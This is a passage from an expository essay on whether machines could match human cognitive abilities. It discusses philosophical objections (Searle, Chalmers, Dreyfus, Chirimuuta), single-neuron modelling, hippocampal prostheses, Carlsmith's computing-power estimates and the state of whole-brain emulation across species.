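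Searle compares a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, and to simulated lactation, which produces no milk. Perhaps simulating a mind doesn't produce understanding either. But it can produce real conversation and arithmetic, because the products of these abilities are signals, which is the reason Byrnes gave when he contrasted the brain with the spleen. A computer that accurately simulates a person adding 17 and 25 produces the real answer, 42.

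If the Chinese room argument succeeds, it shows that a machine could do all the cognitive work that people do without understanding any of it, and perhaps without being conscious. It does not refute the claim that machines could match human abilities, nor does it support that claim, because Searle assumes that somebody has already written the program.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In another thought experiment, from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing one of his neurons with a silicon chip. Tiny devices convert incoming electrical signals and chemicals into digital form for the chip, and convert its results back. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and a direct digital link replaces the converters between the two chips. This continues until the brain contains only chips, which still receive signals from the body and control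 its movements.

If each chip sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces, the neighbouring neurons respond as they did before. So do the neurons beyond them, and eventually the muscles. No replacement therefore changes what the person says or does, and once every neuron has been replaced, the brain made of chips has all the abilities of the original.

Chalmers uses this to argue that the final system would be conscious. If it were not, the person's experiences must either have vanished suddenly when a chip replaced one particular neuron, or have faded while she went on describing vivid colours. He finds both implausible. A follower of Searle could reply that her understanding gradually disappears while her conversation stays as good as ever, but would still be conceding that the chips can reproduce her behaviour.

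All this depends on Chalmers's condition that each chip has the right input/output function. Besides receiving and sending spikes, a neuron strengthens and weakens synapses, grows new ones, releases chemicals that can spread to distant cells, and interacts with glia, the brain's other main type of cell. A chip would have to match whichever of these activities affect other cells, and keep doing so for years as the person learned. Chalmers allows for some of this by saying that if glia matter, chips would replace them too. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the laws of nature might sharply limit which materials could perform these functions.

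The thought experiment assumes premise 4 for each cell, so it cannot show that a suitable chip is possible. If neurons did something that no computer could calculate, the first replacement would fail. The thought experiment does reduce what engineers would need to know. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could model a whole person, but here the existing wiring supplies the organisation, and each chip only has to act like one cell. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and small errors in the same direction could add up to a seizure. Prosthetic devices that exchange signals with neurons test a small part of the assumption. Experiments on cells would have to establish how much of a neuron a chip must copy.

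### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, unlike Searle, challenged what AI researchers said their machines would be able to do. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalled that students from MIT's AI laboratory used to tell him in the 1960s that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. But he thought that Newell and Simon, whose symbol systems he evaluated in 1963, had adopted philosophy's old, mistaken belief that a theory made of facts and rules lies behind every kind of intelligent activity.

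*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 article by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, suggests a different account of common sense. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may just learn to recognise typical cases and respond to each in a typical way. If so, a programmer who tries to write down the rules of everyday physics is looking for rules that do not exist. Likewise, using a hammer is a skill, and a person can do it without having a description of hammers in mind.

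A program also has to work out which facts matter. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces this "frame problem" to the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who asked how a program could deal efficiently with everything that an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still identifying thousands of them when its bomb explodes.

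People rarely get stuck like this. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem* points out that someone making coffee does not have to consider and reject the possibility that an evil genius has poisoned it. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed only the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise which situation it was in, which would require another description, and so on without end.

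### Which programs the objection hits

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that obeyed commands about toy blocks, worked because its programmer had decided in advance what could matter. Researchers hoped to extend such miniature worlds until they covered real life, but never managed to. Dreyfus and Dreyfus judged that the common-sense problem had blocked all progress in theoretical AI for the decade before 1988.

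A program's rules don't have to be about hammers, liquids or birthday parties, so the objection doesn't apply to every computer. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a network of neuron-like units that learned to tell patterns apart. Its learning rule adjusted the strengths of the connections after a wrong answer and did not refer to any particular pattern. Such a network follows an algorithm at every step, yet nobody has to write down rules for the skill it acquires. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

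By 1988 the brothers had drawn this distinction themselves. They wrote that Rosenblatt had been right about how hard it would be to formalise the everyday world, and that his approach, which most AI researchers had abandoned by 1970, was "a live option" again.

Hubert Dreyfus still had doubts about neural networks. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his best-known book, he argued that they might not generalise as people do, because any set of examples fits many patterns. The sequence 2, 4, 6 can continue with 8, or with 10 if each new number is the sum of the previous two. A network might learn a pattern that no person would find sensible. He thought a network might need the size and structure of a brain, along with human needs and a humanlike body, to share people's sense of which things are similar.

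Language models have neither, yet they have learned a good deal from text about what people consider relevant. They still make mistakes. *ProRAC* (2025) tested models on three sets of problems about the effects of actions. DeepSeek-V3 did consistently well, but models sometimes lost track of an object's state or overlooked an indirect effect. *ProRAC* connects these mistakes with the frame problem. Still, a program that is occasionally wrong about what an action has changed does much better than Dennett's second and third robots, which never acted. Dreyfus's objection remains a good reason not to expect anyone to produce common sense by writing down its rules.

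### Intelligence with a body

Dreyfus's remarks about the body belong to a wider view called embodied cognition, which holds that thinking grows out of perceiving and acting. He drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this account, as a woman gets to know a city, its streets come to look different to her, and she responds directly to what she sees rather than consulting a map stored in her head.

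The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on similar principles in the 1980s. They checked their sensors instead of keeping an internal model of their surroundings, which would have gone out of date whenever something moved. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but compared the robots to ants because they responded only to fixed features of their environment.

He had more hope for the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits recognise smells. Freeman reported that every neuron in the olfactory bulb, a brain area that processes smell, helps recognise every smell. After a sniff, the bulb's activity settles towards one of several stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern reflects what the smell has meant to the rabbit in the past, and learning a new smell shifts all the other patterns. Freeman contrasted this with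 computer memory, in which a new item leaves the old ones unchanged.

But a computer can also run a network that has attractors. The physicist John Hopfield described one kind in 1982. For example, a network of four units, each in state + or −, can store the memory + − + −. The connection between two units has strength +1 if their states match in the memory and −1 if they differ. Suppose the network starts at + + + −, so that the second unit is wrong. Each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the strength of their connection, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new state. The second unit's total is −3, so it switches to −. The other three keep their signs, and the network has recovered its memory. Storing a second memory changes the strength of all six connections, so it affects the first one too. A rabbit's brain is far more complicated, but having attractors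 does not show that it does something computers cannot do.

Dreyfus concluded that a program with human intelligence would have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. Building that model would be very hard, but the need for it is a claim about what the program should contain, not an objection to programs as such. Under Premise 1, human abilities already come from the brain working with its body. An algorithm can use signals from cameras and pressure sensors to drive a robot's motors.

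A body's mechanics can also produce movement that a program would otherwise have to control. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer, because of the way their weight swings. So a program copied from a human brain would need a suitable body, whether real or simulated. But people who become paralysed can still do mathematics, which suggests that much of human intelligence, once acquired, does not depend on movement. It is not yet known whether a machine could acquire all of it through training without ever having a body.

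### Relevance in a large world

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the problem of relevance into an argument against every kind of algorithm. They distinguish a "small world", in which someone has defined all the problems in advance, from the "large world" in which organisms live. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. An algorithm can work only within a small world that somebody has defined for it.
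2. In the large world, indefinitely many features might matter, and the relevant ones share no property by which anyone could define them in advance.
3. An organism must therefore pick out what is relevant before it can apply any rule. If it used a rule to do this, it would need another rule to determine what the first should consider, and so on.
4. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so they must do it by a process that is not algorithmic.

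Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to the way living things build and maintain themselves. An organism can die, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas a machine has only the goals somebody gave it.

Steps 1 and 2 conflate the form of a program's input with what the input can be about. For example, a programmer who chooses black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots as the input format has defined every possible input in advance, all 2<sup>10,000</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>3,010</sup>. Yet these include pictures of tools that nobody has invented and animals that have not yet evolved. The programmer need not know which pictures will matter or how to sort them. A human eye also has a limited number of receptors, and people cope with an ill-defined world using such senses. Nobody can define in advance what is relevant, but that does not show that picking it out is uncomputable.

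The regress in step 3 stops when some mechanism responds to a feature without first deciding whether to consider it. Jaeger and colleagues' simplest example is such a mechanism. A bacterium swims towards food by an evolved automatism, which they count as basic relevance realization. Biologists can describe its method as a short procedure in which the bacterium keeps going while the concentration of food rises and turns in a random direction more often when it falls. A computer can follow this procedure too, and could get it from a programmer or from training rather than from natural selection.

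Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, but deny that they can capture it completely. They rely on a model of life that has been simulated on a computer, and reply in a footnote that the issue is whether anyone can fully formalise life, not whether life is computable. But premise 4 concerns computability, and a machine with human-level abilities would not have to reproduce everything that living things might ever do or become. Jaeger and colleagues also suggest that organisms are a counterexample to the physical Church–Turing thesis. Yet they hold that organisms obey the known laws of physics, and do not identify a physical quantity in the brain that a computer would get wrong.

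*Closing the Loop* (2024) agrees that algorithms cannot fully capture relevance realization, but objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only conventional computers. Engineers might be able to build a machine that used whatever unconventional computation organisms rely on, just as they might build one that used Penrose's proposed law.

The objection has more force for goals. Human cognitive work includes noticing problems and judging whether they are worth solving, so a machine that could handle only the problems people gave it would fall short of human level. Jaeger and colleagues think machines will always fall short in this way because nothing matters to a machine. But choosing a good research question requires telling promising questions from unpromising ones, which may not require a fear of death. People could test a machine for this ability by giving it a field to work in and no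 question to answer.

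## Experiments on neurons and estimates of the hardware needed

In his thought experiment, Chalmers assumes that a chip could send the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Whether that is realistic depends on how complicated neurons are, which researchers have begun to measure. Their results also affect estimates of how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain, and so what "fast enough" means in the conclusion of the main argument.

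### Imitating a single neuron

McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron as a switch that turns on when enough inputs arrive together. A real neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses, most of them on branching extensions called dendrites. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much more complex such a cell is than a switch by finding how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate it.

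The researchers first simulated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses and random inputs. Using 5,000 seconds of the results, a network was trained to predict whether the neuron was firing from the last 80 milliseconds of input. It did this almost perfectly with a single unit between input and output. The weight the network gave to each input shrank exponentially with the input's age, matching the rate at which charge leaks out of the model neuron.

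They mainly tried to imitate a much more detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex. Other researchers had based this model on a rat neuron, reproducing the shape of its dendrites and the behaviour of a dozen ion channels. Small networks could not imitate the model, but one with seven layers of 128 units explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. In predicting spikes to the millisecond, it scored 0.9911 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2021 journal version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* says five to eight layers are needed, and that the network also performed well on inputs very unlike its training examples. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Jerusalem research centre where the three worked, equates this to 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for one real one.

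A network can score 0.99 and still make many errors, because a neuron is silent in almost every millisecond. If the network wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, it would add about two false spikes a second, and many cortical neurons fire less often than that. Some of these errors would be real spikes predicted slightly too early or too late. Still, anyone replacing a neuron with such a network would have to check how the errors affected the rest of the circuit.

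Most of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors. The current through one depends on the local voltage, which depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of one input therefore depends on which others arrive near it and when. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched it equally well.

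The task requires at most seven layers, since training may have failed to find a smaller network that works. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a 2023 study that trained a similar network, points out that the original results barely improved beyond four layers. Even the seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, which means much of that model's biological detail was unnecessary for predicting its output.

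The network imitated a model because nobody can yet collect the same data from a living cell. An experimenter would have to know when a signal arrived at each of thousands of synapses. No technique can record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, or stimulate them all, according to Carlsmith (2020) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. The detailed model may therefore lack some of the real cell's complexity, and it may also include complexity that makes no difference in a living brain.

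The retina is easier to study because its input is light, which experimenters can control. Carlsmith lists a three-layer network that predicted how cells in a salamander's retina would respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with about 0.8 for the cells' own reliability. That is good evidence for fairly simple models of the retina, but neurons deep in the cortex may be harder to model.

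### Computation in human dendrites

In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported recordings from slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They found an unusual kind of electrical pulse in the dendrites. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, the pulse is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and stronger input dampens it. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes how a dendrite can therefore respond to either of two input pathways alone but not to both together, a function logicians call "exclusive or".

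A simple switch that adds up its inputs cannot compute this function. It needs a threshold above zero to stay off when there is no input, and each input's weight must reach that threshold for the switch to turn on for either input alone. But then the two weights together exceed the threshold, so the switch also turns on for both inputs, when it should stay off. A network of such switches needs a second layer to compute the function, whereas a human dendrite can apparently do it alone. The 2025 review reports that in computer models, a human neuron could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes in its branches at once, compared with 14 in a rat's.

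Neurons are evidently more capable than McCulloch and Pitts assumed, but this doesn't make them hard to imitate. A computer can work out "exclusive or" in a single step. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed neuron model, compared with 82% for a single layer. They were predicting average firing rates, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues were predicting individual spikes. The extra layers in the later network may therefore be needed to predict precise timing, and neuroscientists disagree about how often the brain depends on such timing. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many cases but not all.

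Some circuits also work well even when their parts vary widely. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce a rhythm that controls its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths could produce nearly the same rhythm. An artificial neuron in such a circuit would therefore not have to match the original exactly. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that real neurons also switch smoothly between different rhythms, which most computer models of them cannot do.

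### Devices that stand in for neurons

The cochlear implant is the most successful artificial replacement for part of the nervous system. In a healthy ear, hair cells turn vibrations into nerve signals. When these cells have died, the implant picks up sound with a microphone, divides it into frequency bands and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, typically through 12 to 22 electrodes. The nerve has about 30,000 fibres, so the signal is crude, yet many users learn to follow speech in a quiet room. Surgeons had fitted more than a million of these devices by 2022. They show that a brain can make good use of artificial signals, but they replace a sense organ, and the user's own brain still has to make sense of the speech.

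Researchers have come closer to replacing a cognitive function in the hippocampus, where signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1 as the brain forms a memory. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes how Theodore Berger and his colleagues damaged this connection in rats with a chemical and bridged it with a chip. The chip recorded spikes in CA3, calculated how CA1 would normally respond, and stimulated CA1 accordingly. Rats with the chip succeeded in more than 90% of trials of a memory task, compared with less than 50% for damaged rats without it. The chip replaced only this connection, and the rats still relied on their own neurons on both sides of it.

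Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a similar system in people in 2018. They fitted a model to recordings from each patient's hippocampus and used it to stimulate CA1 while the patient was memorising images. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, report that the eight patients' performance improved by about 35%. They warn that nobody has yet shown this effect in larger groups or a wider range of tasks. Stimulating the hippocampus at a high frequency without such a model often makes memory worse, so the signal pattern seems to matter.

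*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a later trial, in which 14 epilepsy patients viewed images of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, the researchers calculated a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category and applied it when the patient saw an image from that category. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed significantly in 37.9% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns were not very accurate.

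In both human trials, the device assisted a hippocampus that still worked at least partly. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (2022), from the same research programme, argues that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output. Nobody has done that in a person, and *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, calls memory devices "still largely exploratory".

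Other engineers build single artificial neurons. In 2019 Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues described silicon circuits that closely reproduced the voltage of two types of rat neuron under many patterns of injected current. This comparison with living cells left out the dendrites, because the current went straight into the cell body. In 2025 Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and colleagues described an artificial neuron that runs at about 0.1 volts, close to the voltage of a real one, and connected it to living heart muscle cells so that it could respond to their activity. *Advances in neuroprostheses* mentions a system that sends signals in the other direction. Its two electronic neurons, joined by a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on its past current), triggered electrical responses in living brain tissue. These experiments show that artificial and living cells can exchange signals,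 but no artificial neuron in them took over a living neuron's role in memory or thought.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Even if engineers could copy a neuron perfectly, a brain has a great many of them. Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match everything the human brain can do, given the right program. His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons and multiply by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of each one:

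| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The spike rates are lower than in many earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 a second. Neurons can briefly fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged just 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

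The low figure for operations per spike is based on a model in which a synapse adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high figure allows for complications, such as the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over several milliseconds.

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires, possibly a thousand or more times a second, even while the neuron is silent. Carlsmith estimates that this also takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Learning adds to the total, but most of the learning rules experts suggested to him would increase it by a small factor, often about two.

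He compared the result with estimates made in other ways. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina, and scaled this up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. Another approach uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature that minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most useful operations the brain can perform each second.

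Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at less than 10%. He stressed that the evidence is far from conclusive and that experts disagree. Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation mostly favoured levels of detail that would need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>. Byrnes argued in 2023 that about 10<sup>14</sup> would probably be enough, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithms could run them without simulating neurons.

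### If neurons are more complicated

The complexity of a neuron is the least certain part of the estimate. The seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues does about 9.2 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond it simulates. That is about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second for one neuron, and 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. The total is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

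The table below uses Carlsmith's figures to compare this with other models. The last column gives the number of Nvidia B200s needed to do the arithmetic. The B200 is an AI chip in wide use in 2026 that does about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 10<sup>13</sup> | less than 1 |
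| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 10<sup>17</sup> | 50 |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 million |
| The detailed model it imitates | 10<sup>24</sup> (very rough) | 500 million |

There are several reasons to doubt that a machine would need anything close to the figures in the last two rows. Carlsmith notes that needing a large network to predict a neuron does not mean the neuron can do whatever the network can, just as a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer even though predicting one may take a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by training a real neuron to do something that normally requires a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

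The shape of dendrites also limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A simple model uses 1,000 operations to add them up and 10 more to determine whether the neuron fires. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and transforms the result before passing it on, the total rises only 11%, from 1,010 operations to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, signals from one branch have few ways to mix with those from another, so the number of these transformations can't grow without limit. This argument assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step. If it processes inputs only when a spike arrives but has to update each branch every millisecond, the branches can account for most of the computation.

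The brain's energy use provides another check. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that neurons and synapses use at least 100,000 times the physical minimum of energy for each bit they handle. At that rate, 20 watts is enough for about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second, far below 10<sup>21</sup>. But the estimate concerns electrical signalling, and much of the chemistry inside a cell may use less energy per bit.

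### Memory and electricity

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimate with Nvidia's V100, a chip that did about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. A B200 is about 20 times as fast and exceeds his median estimate, but a chip would need more than speed to run a brain.

Memory is probably a tighter limit. The estimates that Carlsmith collected suggest that recording a synapse's strength takes about five bits or fewer, so one byte should be enough. At one byte each, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has about 190 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the synapses would take roughly 500 to 5,000 of them, and more if the computer also had to store which neurons each synapse connects. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain-scale simulation, he could not store all the synapses, so he had to regenerate the connections at every step.

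A B200 uses about 1,000 watts, 50 times as much as a brain. Five hundred of them use half a megawatt, 25,000 times as much as a brain. The silicon neurons of 2019 were far more efficient, at about 140 billionths of a watt each, but 86 billion of them would still use 12 kilowatts.

These are large differences, but people can pay for more energy than a body can supply. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, half a megawatt costs $40 an hour. The chips would cost more: at an assumed $35,000 each, 500 of them come to $17.5 million, or about $400 an hour over five years of constant use. Some lawyers and surgeons charge as much. Copies of the same simulated brain could also share one set of stored synapses, as long as they did not learn different things. In the table's worst case short of the full detailed model, matching one person would take a million chips and a gigawatt of power, the output of a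 large power station.

Creating the program takes computing power too. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train. A brain that performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 20 times that to train GPT-4, released in 2023. So if Carlsmith's median is right, AI companies already have enough computing power to repeat a human lifetime of learning, provided they find a method as efficient as the brain's.

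### Chirimuuta's objection

The strongest practical objection is that a computer could do the brain's work only at an impossible cost. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), sets aside the question of whether a process could run in another material in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
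2. That description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

A laptop passes, but many things that are medium independent in principle fail in practice. For example, nobody could build one of Babbage's mechanical computers large and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

Chirimuuta argues that the brain fails too, because it evolved under pressure to save energy. Her example is a person who signals by moving one arm. Each signal carries one bit if the code uses only "up" and "down", and three bits if the receiver can tell eight angles apart. The eight-angle code carries more information, but it is harder to transfer to something that does not bend like an arm. A digital computer uses the simpler kind of code. It ignores most of the physical properties of its parts and uses energy to run fans that stop those properties from interfering. Neurons need a lot of energy,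 so she thinks they must have evolved to use every property of living cells that could carry information with little energy.

Much of that information is chemical. Neurons carry many kinds of molecular sensor, and local chemical reactions do much of the brain's signalling with less energy than spikes would need. Chirimuuta says that artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave this chemistry out. A description that included every relevant molecule might meet the second, but it would be impractical to run. She concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware, and that living tissue may be the only feasible route to it.

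This argument gives a good reason to expect that the brain uses its material efficiently. It doesn't establish how much hardware a digital substitute would need, and Chirimuuta acknowledges that researchers still need to make such estimates. The amount depends heavily on which details matter. Suppose that each synapse needed 100 chemical quantities, each updated ten times a second using ten operations per update. The whole brain would then need 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or 500 to 5,000 B200s, which is no more than its memory might require anyway. Ten updates a second may be enough for much of the chemistry, since signals that depend on diffusion can take seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes. By contrast, the neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating every molecule in a brain in real time would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s. If human abilities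 depended on that level of detail, Chirimuuta would be right about digital simulations of the brain.

### Matching the brain without copying it

Chirimuuta's conclusion is about machines that work by approximating the brain's algorithms, and her definition of human-like intelligence includes consciousness and understanding. She does not rule out that artificial networks could have, or already have, an "alien form of information processing" that people might want to call intelligence. Such processing is compatible with human-level intelligence in the sense of doing the same cognitive work as humans.

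A computer can sometimes do the same calculation as a physical device without simulating the device's physics. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers by adding lengths marked on two strips of wood. Simulating the atoms in the wood would take an enormous amount of computation, but a pocket calculator can simply do the multiplication. Something similar may be true of a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think the physics of its dendrites and cell body carries out operations such as multiplication and taking logarithms, which a computer can do directly.

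Carlsmith similarly notes that his own estimate, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, could be enough to match a brain without being the least that would work. He gives the example of someone who plans a brick bridge by studying an old steel one and calculating how many bricks would do the same job. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

The weakness in this reply is that people know how to multiply but don't know how to do everything a brain does. An engineer can replace a slide rule without copying its wood because she understands what the wood is for. For most brain circuits, neuroscientists can't yet say what task the circuit performs, so they can't tell which of its properties a substitute could leave out. A machine that doesn't copy the brain therefore needs another source for its methods, such as training on examples or experience.

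## Software models of whole nervous systems

Engineers could try to copy a whole brain circuit without knowing what it is for. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has made one for any animal, but researchers have built partial models of several nervous systems. These models give some evidence of how much a computer can reproduce and what measurements that would require.

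*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on modelling whole nervous systems in five species. It illustrates the difference between copying behaviour and copying a brain with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The survey's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires an emulation, at a minimum, to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell and run at the timescale of individual spikes.

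### Recording, mapping and modelling

The first step is to record the activity of neurons in a living animal. Researchers often alter the neurons genetically so that they glow when active, and film them through a microscope. This method can cover many cells, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, too slow to catch every spike. Electrodes are fast enough but reach far fewer cells. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each cell.

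The second step is to map the wiring, which requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It leaves out how strong each synapse is and how each cell responds to its inputs.

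In the third step, programmers write equations for each neuron and connect the neurons according to the map. They adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings, then test it on recordings they did not use. They can also connect the model to a simulated body. Ideally the recordings and the map come from the same animal, but few such datasets exist.

Progress varies greatly between species:

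| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several animals | About half the neurons | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, once a second | Single circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Whole brain, without separating every cell | Whole brain, with simple neurons |
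| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, twice a second | Regions of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Hundreds of neurons | Simplified networks with guessed wiring |

The zebrafish may soon provide the best test of all three steps together. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the researchers expected to finish its connectome in 2026.

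### Why a map of the worm was not enough

John White and his colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. Forty years later nobody has fully emulated it, and sceptics often cite this as evidence against the idea that brain algorithms can run on chips. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain, would expect this failure. But a modern computer can easily simulate the worm's 300 or so neurons, so the problem must lie in the model.

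The wiring map lacks much of the information needed to build the model. Many of the worm's neurons respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so researchers have to measure how each one behaves, and they have done this for only a few. The neurons also influence each other without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and watched how the rest responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of this chemical signalling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no model of the worm includes neuropeptides.

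The worm's neural activity is also hard to record. Schons notes that its head swings by nearly twice its width every second as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover half the neurons in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that can move. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also vary between individual worms, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may not represent either worm accurately.

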